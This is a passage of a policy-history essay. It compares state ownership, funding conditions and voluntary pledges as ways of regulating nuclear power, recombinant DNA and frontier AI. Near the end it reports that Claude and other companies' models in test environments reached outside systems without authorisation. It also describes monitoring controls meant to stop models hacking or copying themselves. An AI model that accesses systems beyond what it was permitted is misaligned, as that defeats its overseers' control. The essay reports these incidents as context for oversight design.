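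The change to private ownership of nuclear material took nearly nine years to complete. Under 42 USC 2073, after 1970 the AEC could supply this material to licensed reactor operators only by selling it, and existing leases had to end by 30 June 1973. Companies then owned their uranium, but for many years they still depended mainly on government plants to enrich it.

The government gave up ownership of nuclear fuel but kept the power to seize it and close plants, so ownership was probably the less important of the two controls once the industry was running. Ownership had mattered more at the beginning, when no company could start without asking the government for fuel.

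### The Fermi reactor

The licensing system faced its first serious test in January 1956. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The companies named the reactor after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

The design was a fast breeder, a reactor that makes at least as much plutonium as the fuel it consumes. Fast neutrons from a core of enriched uranium turn some of the ordinary uranium in a surrounding blanket into plutonium. Liquid sodium carries the heat away because water would slow the neutrons, but sodium can burn in air or explode on contact with water.

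The AEC's own experience with fast reactors was worrying. On 29 November 1955 its small experimental breeder in Idaho partly melted in an accident that lasted about two seconds. The operators had deliberately cut the coolant flow for a test, and the fuel rods bowed as they heated, which sped up the chain reaction instead of slowing it. The operator misunderstood an order and first used a slow shutdown method.

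The safety advisers met on 3 June 1956 and reported three days later that they had too little information to be confident that the plant could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. They wanted proof that an overheating core would damp its own reaction and that the building could contain a meltdown. They doubted that experiments could provide this proof by the company's planned start date. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95 per cent confident that the experiments would succeed, but said that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 per cent.

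The AEC also had political reasons to move quickly. Congressman Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore wanted the government to build six reactors itself, and the House rejected their bill by only 203 votes to 191 in late July. The threat of public ownership made the AEC impatient, because each private plant was evidence that the government did not need to build its own. Under hostile questioning on 28 June, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony in August, although the commissioners had not yet voted on the permit.

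Murray revealed the advisers' conclusions to the same committee the next day because he wanted more money for research. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked for the full report. The AEC sent it on the condition that he keep it confidential, and he returned it. The AEC refused a similar request from the governor of Michigan. Price had already given the applicant a copy in mid-June, so the company had read the warning about its reactor while Congress and the state were still trying to get the report.

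The company responded in July by promising a programme of tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional", although every construction permit was already conditional under the rules. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the agency was doing something it "ordinarily would not do" but said waiting might delay a very important programme. The chairman of the safety committee told his members he thought the outcome was satisfactory for the time being, because the company still had to resolve their doubts before it could run the plant.

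On 31 August, three labour unions with many members in the area asked for a hearing. According to the Michigan Law Review's *Atomic Energy Law*, they claimed that the reactor endangered their members' health, safety and property. Those fears were reasonable, but the unions also favoured publicly owned power, and Anderson had suggested to the head of the United Automobile Workers that his union step in. The AEC granted a hearing and allowed building to continue. In October it released the advisers' report and conceded that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake. It reaffirmed the permit in 1959, in effect judging its own earlier decision.

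In 1960 the federal appeals court in Washington set the permit aside. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in June 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians*. The majority held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, in which the AEC could leave its definite finding on safety until the company applied to operate. It also held that the AEC did not need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city. Justice William Douglas, in dissent, argued that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the applicant over the public. The problem he identified is a weakness of two-stage licensing, and it is most serious for private plants, because refusing permission to operate could ruin the owner.

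The reactor first ran at low power in August 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal lining blocked the flow of sodium, and part of the fuel melted. The building held and nobody was hurt. Brooks had written in 1956 that new designs always bring surprises, some of them in details that look trivial. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

The AEC had ample power to stop this project and chose not to use it, so the case is poor evidence that private ownership weakens a regulator. Private ownership did give opponents a way to challenge the project. They forced a public hearing and took the agency to court, which people living downwind of Hanford could not do over the 1949 iodine release.

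### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

If a reactor contaminates a city, lawsuits could bankrupt a private owner and the firms that supplied the parts, whereas taxpayers can cover the damage from a government reactor. In the mid-1950s insurance companies offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get. But an AEC study published in March 1957 estimated that a severe, though very unlikely, accident near a city could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage.

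The companies said they would not bear the risk. The chairman of Consolidated Edison, which was building Indian Point, said it would finish the plant but not load fuel until someone settled the insurance question. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that his company would stop work on Dresden without a new law.

Congress responded in August 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The act required reactor owners to hold as much insurance as the private market offered, at first $60 million, and committed the government to paying the next $500 million of claims. It capped the total liability of everyone involved in a single accident at the sum of the two, $560 million, though Congress could vote to provide more money.

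Walker and Wellock describe the $500 million as a rather arbitrary figure, which Anderson chose to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. The cap would have covered about eight per cent of the property damage in the AEC's own worst case. Owners paid the government $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat their reactor could produce, so the owner of a large early plant of 600,000 kilowatts paid $18,000 a year for $500 million of cover. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's layer of cover with a scheme that requires every reactor owner to contribute after a serious accident at any plant.

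The AEC did not need such a law for its own reactors, since the government bore the risk and had long indemnified its contractors. Private ownership therefore exposed a need for public money that had been hidden under state ownership. The Act also weakened the threat of lawsuits by capping companies' liability.

But the companies' need for insurance gave Congress a chance to tighten the rules. After the Fermi permit, Anderson wanted to give the safety committee a basis in law, publish its reports on licence applications and require a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes, but it accepted them because he had attached them to the insurance bill and it did not want to endanger the rest of the bill.

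Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's military and promotional duties gradually damaged its credibility on safety. After the Fermi permit, Anderson's staff had considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because there were too few specialists to staff a separate regulator. Congress split the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975.

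### A warning against state control, or a model for AI

Commentators on AI have drawn opposite lessons from the AEC. In *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (The Hill, 2023), James Erwin of the lobbying group Americans for Tax Reform calls the agency a cautionary tale against nationalising AI. He argues that it put weapons ahead of electricity that might have become almost free, and that its environmental record discredited nuclear power. His point about weapons is fair, but his claim about electricity is not, because reactors were expensive to build whoever owned them. Participants at an industry symposium in 1957 expected no quick profits for a decade.

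Rod Adams, an advocate of nuclear power, gives a more detailed version in *The First Atomic Age* (The Freeman, 1995). He blames the industry's stagnation on its origins as a "socialist enterprise". He complains that the 1954 Act left the government owning the fuel and officials setting the fee for it. By his account, officials, utilities and the navy's contractors then agreed on large water-cooled reactors derived from submarine engines, and inventors with other ideas had no say.

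Adams is persuasive about reactor design, since American power reactors did largely follow the navy's, but less persuasive about the fuel. The AEC waived its fees for early demonstration plants. A New Jersey utility announced a large reactor in December 1963, while the government still held title to all enriched uranium, and a wave of orders followed. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of that decade, after private ownership of the fuel had become the rule. High building costs and slower growth in demand for electricity explain that collapse better than the legacy of government ownership.

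Secrecy before 1954 held companies back, as they told Congress at the time. It probably delayed them by a few years rather than eight, because no reactor anywhere generated electricity until the AEC's small breeder in Idaho did so in December 1951.

Complaints about overregulation have also continued without state ownership. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, follows efforts to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 1979 to the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order by President Trump. The agency owns no reactors or fuel, so if it is too slow or too strict, the cause lies in how it licenses.

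In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argue that the 1954 Act let private firms commercialise a disruptive technology under a single federal regulator, and that the United States needs similarly clear and central rules for AI. Their description of the law is accurate, and the Act shows that private ownership is compatible with strict licensing.

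The Fermi case complicates the recommendation, though. The single regulator was also the industry's chief promoter, and it withheld a safety warning from the governor of the state where the reactor was to be built. A central AI agency could fail in the same way if Congress also told it to keep the country ahead of China, and de La Bruyère and Picarsic do want regulation that encourages commercial development.

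The order of events is a more serious difficulty for the model. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the regulator was already more than seven years old. It had laboratories, experienced staff and all the fuel, and the law forbade anyone to own a power reactor without its consent. Licensing relaxed a ban, so the companies gained from it and had reason to support it. Frontier AI developers buy their chips from other private companies and were selling their products before any American agency had authority to license them, so a licence would take away a freedom they already have.

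This makes licensing harder to pass, though not impossible, as the drug law of 1938 showed.

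## Recombinant DNA: one technology with public and private developers

Genetic engineering had public and private developers almost from the start, whereas the state owned nuclear reactors for years before private companies did. By the end of the 1970s, federally funded university laboratories and investor-funded companies were using the same technique, but federal safety rules bound only the universities. This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in nuclear history, though still a rough one, because the universities began first and the companies wanted to grow bacteria in much larger volumes.

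Recombinant DNA can give a bacterium a new ability, such as making human insulin. Biologists feared they might accidentally create something harmful. Relatives of the bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, live in the human gut, and a strain that acquired a toxin gene might infect people and spread. Biochemists did much of the early work and, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, had less experience than microbiologists in managing such risks.

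### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers of recombinant DNA. The academy convened a panel under the biochemist Paul Berg in April 1974. One prompt, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, was an experiment that had copied animal DNA in bacteria, suggesting that researchers could copy almost any gene this way. In July the panel asked scientists to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

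About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could proceed if the precautions matched the estimated risk. These precautions included physical containment in better-sealed laboratories, later graded from P1 to P4, and biological containment, which meant using strains that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory or spread to people.

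The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, about two years after the panel called for self-restraint. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, recalled that by that time the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists", who had largely designed them.

### The condition attached to federal money

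As NIH director, Fredrickson already had the authority to set rules for the researchers his agency paid, so he needed no new law. The Atomic Energy Commission had much the same authority to set rules for its contractors. Fredrickson insisted on holding a public hearing, although he was not required to.

Under the guidelines, a scientist classified each experiment by risk, and a biosafety committee at the university checked the work. For riskier experiments, the university also sent the NIH a signed document that described the work and certified that it complied. The NIH could cut off funding to anyone who broke the rules. If an institution took NIH money for recombinant DNA research, all its recombinant DNA projects had to comply, whoever paid for them. Other federal agencies agreed to apply the guidelines after President Ford wrote to them in September 1976.

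Funding therefore gave the government weaker versions of an owner's three powers, to look, to stop and to punish. The power to look depended on universities reporting on their own staff. *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a 1981 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and the most detailed assessment from the time, described three known violations, none of which had threatened anyone's health. It could not determine whether the number was low because researchers followed the rules or because violations went undetected. It also cited a science writer who had spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976, where it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the young researchers. In November 1980 the NIH abolished the signed documents and left nearly all monitoring to the universities.

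The NIH had a conflict of interest like the AEC's. Its mission was to promote biomedical research, and in June 1980 its director said publicly that it must avoid the role of regulator.

### What the government asked of companies

Companies that took no federal grants had no federal funding to lose under this system, so the NIH could only ask them to comply. It began reviewing their plans in September 1979 and added a section on voluntary compliance to the guidelines in January 1980. A company could set up its own biosafety committee and submit its plans to the NIH's advisory committee. Most submissions concerned cultures of more than 10 litres, which the guidelines allowed only by exception.

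Companies feared disclosure most. An application could reveal how a firm modified and grew its bacteria, and federal law generally gave anyone who asked access to government records. Fredrickson conceded that the NIH had only limited means of protecting such data. The scheme therefore let a company show its material to a government information officer before filing it. If the officer would not treat something as a trade secret, the company could leave it out, even if it mattered for safety. The committee also discussed company applications in closed session, and some members who objected to the secrecy stayed away.

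The government offered at least one reward for taking part. According to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, an inventor could get a patent decision up to six months sooner by certifying compliance with the guidelines. The inventor could still skip any provision that would make him lose proprietary or patent rights.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that "most industries" had decided to comply with the guidelines. Nobody could calculate a reliable compliance rate, because no federal rule required companies to disclose recombinant DNA work. Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a bill in January 1980 that would have required companies to notify the government of such work, but Congress took no action on it.

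In May 1979 the advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support mandatory compliance for institutions without NIH funding. Joseph Califano, the secretary of the department that included the NIH, kept the scheme voluntary. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee appeared to approve projects that it had no authority to control. The committee had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. Early on, the NIH made some approvals conditional on a right to inspect, and it carried out at least one inspection. From September 1980 each company's own committee judged whether its plant met the standard.

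### Why Congress passed no law

The government had tried to close this gap. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that no combination of existing laws clearly covered all recombinant DNA research. The administration drafted a bill, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced on 1 April and then rewrote. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the rewritten version would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories. Violators would have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of their licence.

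Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* predicted a federal law that would also cover industry laboratories. Kennedy's bill and its main House counterpart both cleared committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

Scientists did much to stop the bills. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading researchers to read the proposed penalties, and by Fredrickson's account the penalties and an acrimonious public forum two weeks later ended their indifference. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that some who had first raised the alarm were now lobbying against the strictest provisions, because new findings had convinced them that the work could be safe. Infectious disease specialists, who had hardly been consulted on the guidelines, thought the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause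 an epidemic.

The bills' supporters also disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Harvard wanted them to, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university withdrew its support from Representative Paul Rogers's bill after an amendment weakened that provision. Disclosure caused trouble here too. In *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, Latker, a government patent official, warned universities that Kennedy's bill would make them register their projects without specially protecting the information they disclosed.

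Companies also wanted to avoid a statute, but academic scientists did most of the visible lobbying. This weakens the ownership argument's assumption that resistance to regulation comes from private owners. Publicly funded researchers resisted at least as hard, even though the guidelines already bound them, and the companies benefited from their success. Congress probably found it easier to drop the matter because the guidelines, as a condition of funding, already covered most of the laboratories doing the work.

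### How Cambridge bound private laboratories

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), regulated recombinant DNA research when Congress would not. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment, in the densely populated city. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a local newspaper and called hearings (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The city council secured a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, among them clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor.

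The board reported in January 1977, and the Cambridge City Council passed an ordinance the next month, about eight months after the hearings began. The ordinance banned P4 work, required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines and set up a city biohazards committee. It applied to institutions proposing to use the technique, whoever funded them. The city could do this because Massachusetts towns had long had the power to stop activities that might injure public health, and this power did not depend on ownership or funding.

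A 1978 ordinance repealed the city's recombinant DNA rules by mistake, and by spring 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to function. The error came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a private company, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. Reporters and city officials had assumed the rules still stood. The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that, even on that assumption, the city could do little to keep Biogen out if it followed the NIH guidelines.

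Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring of its workers and fees to pay for both, but it objected to an annual review of its permit, which would have let the city close a plant that had cost millions of dollars. The council agreed to a one-time permit followed by yearly inspections, and passed the revised ordinance by eight votes to one in April 1981. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that the ordinance was aimed mainly at private manufacturers.

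Another company, the Genetics Institute, planned a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no such ordinance. But 200 residents turned up to question the plan, and the city considered a complete ban. After a similar dispute in Boston, the company moved to Cambridge in 1982. Scheffler argues that firms came to prefer settled rules to the risk of a sudden ban. In California, by contrast, Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for regulation. When Emeryville passed rules after Cetus had settled there, the company stayed in the hope that the city would not enforce them.

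The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) covers corporations and firms. If the NIH abolished its guidelines, the last version would stay in force in the city.

### Whether the gap did harm

On 4 June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. Biogen's president took samples from the sewers himself. The company said the bacteria were harmless, and it was probably right, but the spill shows that a firm under binding rules could still make a basic mistake.

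In *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that recombinant DNA had harmed anyone's health or the environment, and reported that most experts by then thought the early fears drastically overstated. The NIH had relaxed its guidelines several times, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the standard *E. coli* strain.

The absence of reported violations by companies is weak evidence of compliance, because no federal official had a general right to look for violations. The absence of harm is better evidence, since a serious outbreak would have been hard to hide. An international comparison also suggests that companies complied. The guidelines in Britain, West Germany and Switzerland covered private research, while those in the United States, Japan and France formally covered only government-funded work. The office found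 no publicised breaches by private laboratories in the latter three countries.

Falling estimates of the risk therefore explain the good outcome better than the voluntary scheme does. If the early fears had been right, the country would have been relying on companies that could withhold data and on a committee that could not penalise them. Congress had some reason to let the bills die, because the fears had already begun to fade, although the advisory committee still thought binding rules worthwhile in 1979.

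The companies also faced some regulation. Most of their early products were medicines, and the Food and Drug Administration required a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even one identical to an approved drug. This protected patients, but the agency probably could not use its powers to protect laboratory workers or people living nearby. The threat of lawsuits also gave companies a reason to follow the NIH guidelines, because a court would probably have used them to judge whether a company had been careless.

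### Funding as a substitute for ownership

Funding partly substituted for ownership. It let one agency impose detailed rules less than two years after scientists asked for a pause, while Congress failed to pass a law in the two years that followed. It also gave companies a written standard they had not drafted, which made voluntary compliance more meaningful. But control through funding covers only funded work, and commercial work soon outgrew academic work. According to Scheffler, companies came to account for at least 95 per cent of the technique's use in Greater Boston.

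Like Biogen and unlike Harvard, frontier AI developers do not depend on research grants, so no agency can write rules for them as a condition of support. The government could attach conditions to the AI services it buys, but a company willing to lose that customer could refuse. There is also no large group of publicly funded frontier laboratories whose rules the companies could adopt. AI companies have had more say over the terms of their pledges than biotechnology firms had over the NIH guidelines.

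Local and state governments can still regulate a company that takes no public money, and some American states have begun to do so with AI. Cambridge had leverage over Biogen because the company wanted to be near MIT and needed the city's permits and sewers. States have less leverage over AI companies, which can serve their residents from data centres in other states.

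## Voluntary pledges by AI companies, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

The National Institutes of Health could impose its recombinant DNA guidelines on universities because it paid for their research. In 2023 the White House had no comparable leverage over the companies building frontier AI, and Congress was still holding information sessions on AI. President Biden's staff therefore negotiated voluntary commitments with the companies.

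### Why the administration asked

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and told them they were responsible for the safety of their products. By early June the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, was saying publicly that a set of commitments was coming. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) traces the voluntary approach partly to concern that regulation would move too slowly. "We cannot afford to wait a year or two," Zients said in a podcast interview that month.

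He told Axios (2023) that the government also needed legislation to hire experts and to gain "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". According to Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023), Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, welcomed the pledges but said that legislation was also needed, and he intended to draft some within months.

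Gulf News reported in July 2023 that the voluntary form of the pledges showed the limits of what the administration could do. The same article said European lawmakers were far ahead of Congress with a binding AI Act, and that Thierry Breton, the European Union's commissioner for the internal market, was asking developers to join a non-binding "AI Pact" until the law took effect. Because the developers were privately owned, both governments had to ask for their cooperation, but only the European officials had a law on the way.

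### The eight promises of July 2023

On 21 July seven companies made commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises under three headings.

- **Safety.** The companies would test new models through red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts try to make a model do harm. They would pay particular attention to help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, to cyberattacks, and to models that could copy themselves. They would also share information about risks with each other and with governments, and join a forum for developing common standards.
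- **Security.** They would protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They would also reward outsiders who reported weaknesses.
- **Trust.** They would develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on each major new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. They would do research on social harms such as bias, and build systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

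Some of these promises were specific enough to check, such as having a programme to detect insider threats. Others were so general that they would be hard to break, such as the commitment to "protecting children".

Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model already released. On the day of signing, they therefore covered no publicly available product. They would also never cover a new model that fell slightly short of the July 2023 frontier, however many people used it.

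The commitments set no deadlines or penalties, and they gave no official the right to inspect a company or delay a release. The companies said only that they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. Zients promised to use "every lever" of the federal government to enforce them, but Michigan Public (2023) noted that the White House had no exact plan for making a company comply. The companies could also decide what to share, so the government gained at most a limited ability to see what they were doing.

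Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press quote James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who said that many technology companies have a history of not honouring such pledges. O'Brien and Miller also report that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went beyond the White House text and backed licensing regulation for highly capable models. At least one signatory, Microsoft, was therefore publicly asking for stricter control than the government was able to impose.

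### Later signatories and the Seoul commitments

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". The administration changed the threshold for the new signatories so that the promises about models applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Under the earlier threshold, the promises would have covered almost nothing that a smaller developer was likely to build.

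In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report to the government. The companies' voluntary pledges had been meant to lead to binding rules, and the order was the first of these. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The pledges survived, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

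The next large set of pledges came in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included most of the American developers as well as Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

The main addition was a safety framework that each company was to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set the threshold at which a severe risk from the company's models would become intolerable and explain what the company would do as a model approached it. If the company could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. This came closer than any White House promise to a power to stop development or deployment, although each company would set its own threshold and judge whether a model had crossed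 it.

Some signatories missed the deadline. Mistral was among those with no framework when the Paris summit opened. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft that covered only future models and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date as well and published the final version in August 2025.

Google had a framework on time but faced a different complaint. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety document for the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency, and Google said it had kept them. No government penalised any of these companies, and the commitments gave governments no means to do so. But outsiders could at least see the failures, because the companies had promised in Seoul to publish a particular document by a particular date.

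### Scoring the White House pledges

Checking the White House promises was harder because most of them required no public evidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories, making 480 decisions. For each one, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, supplementing their own searches with an AI search tool and ignoring press reports and leaks.

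Two of the researchers scored every decision separately and agreed on 363 of them, about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The disagreements came largely from vague wording in the promises, so the agreement rate also partly reflects how differently two careful readers could understand what the companies had promised.

Companies earned 53 per cent of the available points on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53 per cent, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37 each. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, scored 13. Scores varied widely by promise.

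| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 14 of 16 |
| Public reporting | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Google |
| Sharing information | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None |
| Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
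| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | None, or Palantir |

The paper has two figures for model weights because its scores for Palantir are inconsistent. The abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, and the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent and Palantir's total from 37 to 47 per cent. Scale AI's total also appears as both 37 and 40 per cent. These differences do not affect the companies at the top of the ranking.

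The high score for labelling is misleading, because any company that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any promise.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, committed the companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights carefully and have good security reasons not to disclose how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that since some companies disclosed their practices, others could say more without helping thieves.

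Other errors favour the companies. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step and did not deduct points for conduct that had the opposite effect.

The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45, although both groups had more than 15 months to carry them out. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government,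 and they did so through separate testing agreements.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and be followed by a public report, perhaps six months after signing. Their example of a good model is a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, though the company is still describing its own conduct.

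### How a pledge can acquire legal force

No law required these promises, but making them can expose a company to legal risk. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter on the newest American pledge, identifies several ways this can happen.

Laws against deception can apply to voluntary pledges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that misleads its customers, and state laws often allow private lawsuits too. If a publicly traded company breaks a promise that matters to investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may treat the promise as a misrepresentation.

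The FTC has used this power on voluntary promises before. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a website host, of using personal information in ways that contradicted what it had told its users, although no federal law had required GeoCities to make those statements. In 2011 the FTC brought similar charges against Facebook and obtained a settlement that turned the company's voluntary promises into a binding order. The large penalty came only after Facebook broke that order, when it agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

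Nobody has publicly reported an FTC or SEC case over a broken White House or Seoul commitment. Vague wording is one likely reason, since an agency would struggle to prove that a company had falsely claimed to be "advancing AI safety research". A published safety framework with stated thresholds would be easier to enforce. Company lawyers therefore have the most reason to advise against the precise promises that Wang and colleagues recommend.

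A pledge can also become binding if a customer, such as a government department, writes the pledge's terms into a purchase contract. A supplier that breaks those terms is then in breach of contract. Arnold & Porter describe this as a possibility and name no contract that has done it with the AI pledges. Courts might also use the pledges to decide what reasonable care requires, so a company that never signed could be judged by its competitors' promises. No court is yet known to have done this.

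Legislatures have already turned pledges into statutes. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as the Seoul signatories had promised to do, and adds fines. The AEC had earlier made private radiation limits binding, and Cambridge had done the same with the NIH guidelines. A pledge can shorten the drafting of such rules, but somebody with legal authority still has to adopt them.

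### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it in their correspondence.

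The accord describes four layers of oversight for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack into technical systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
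3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company corrects what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models, running in test environments, reached outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

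The design closely resembles American law on company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires listed companies to maintain internal financial controls and an independent audit committee, and most larger ones must have an outside auditor examine those controls. A public board inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord copies the four layers but does not make them compulsory. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator, the reports go to its board, and nothing in the four layers is sent to a government office.

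The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves. The text is more open to legislation than his remarks were. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line from it that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The companies added that they would carry out the controls whether or not they were required to.

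The accord covers less ground than the 2023 commitments but provides for more checking. It drops the promises on labels, bias and public reporting. The companies again promised outside testing of their models, and they added outside scrutiny of their own safeguards and named the people inside the firm who must act on the results. The membership is also narrower, since Amazon and Microsoft, both among the original seven, have not signed.

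IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* summarises an Indian analysis from November 2026, which argues that Washington will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. This slightly understates what the government can do, since a federal institute already tests some models by agreement, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials had finished a framework for voluntary reviews of new models by 1 August. But Washington still depends on the companies, because both arrangements require their consent.

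### The Super Intelligence Force and the December dates

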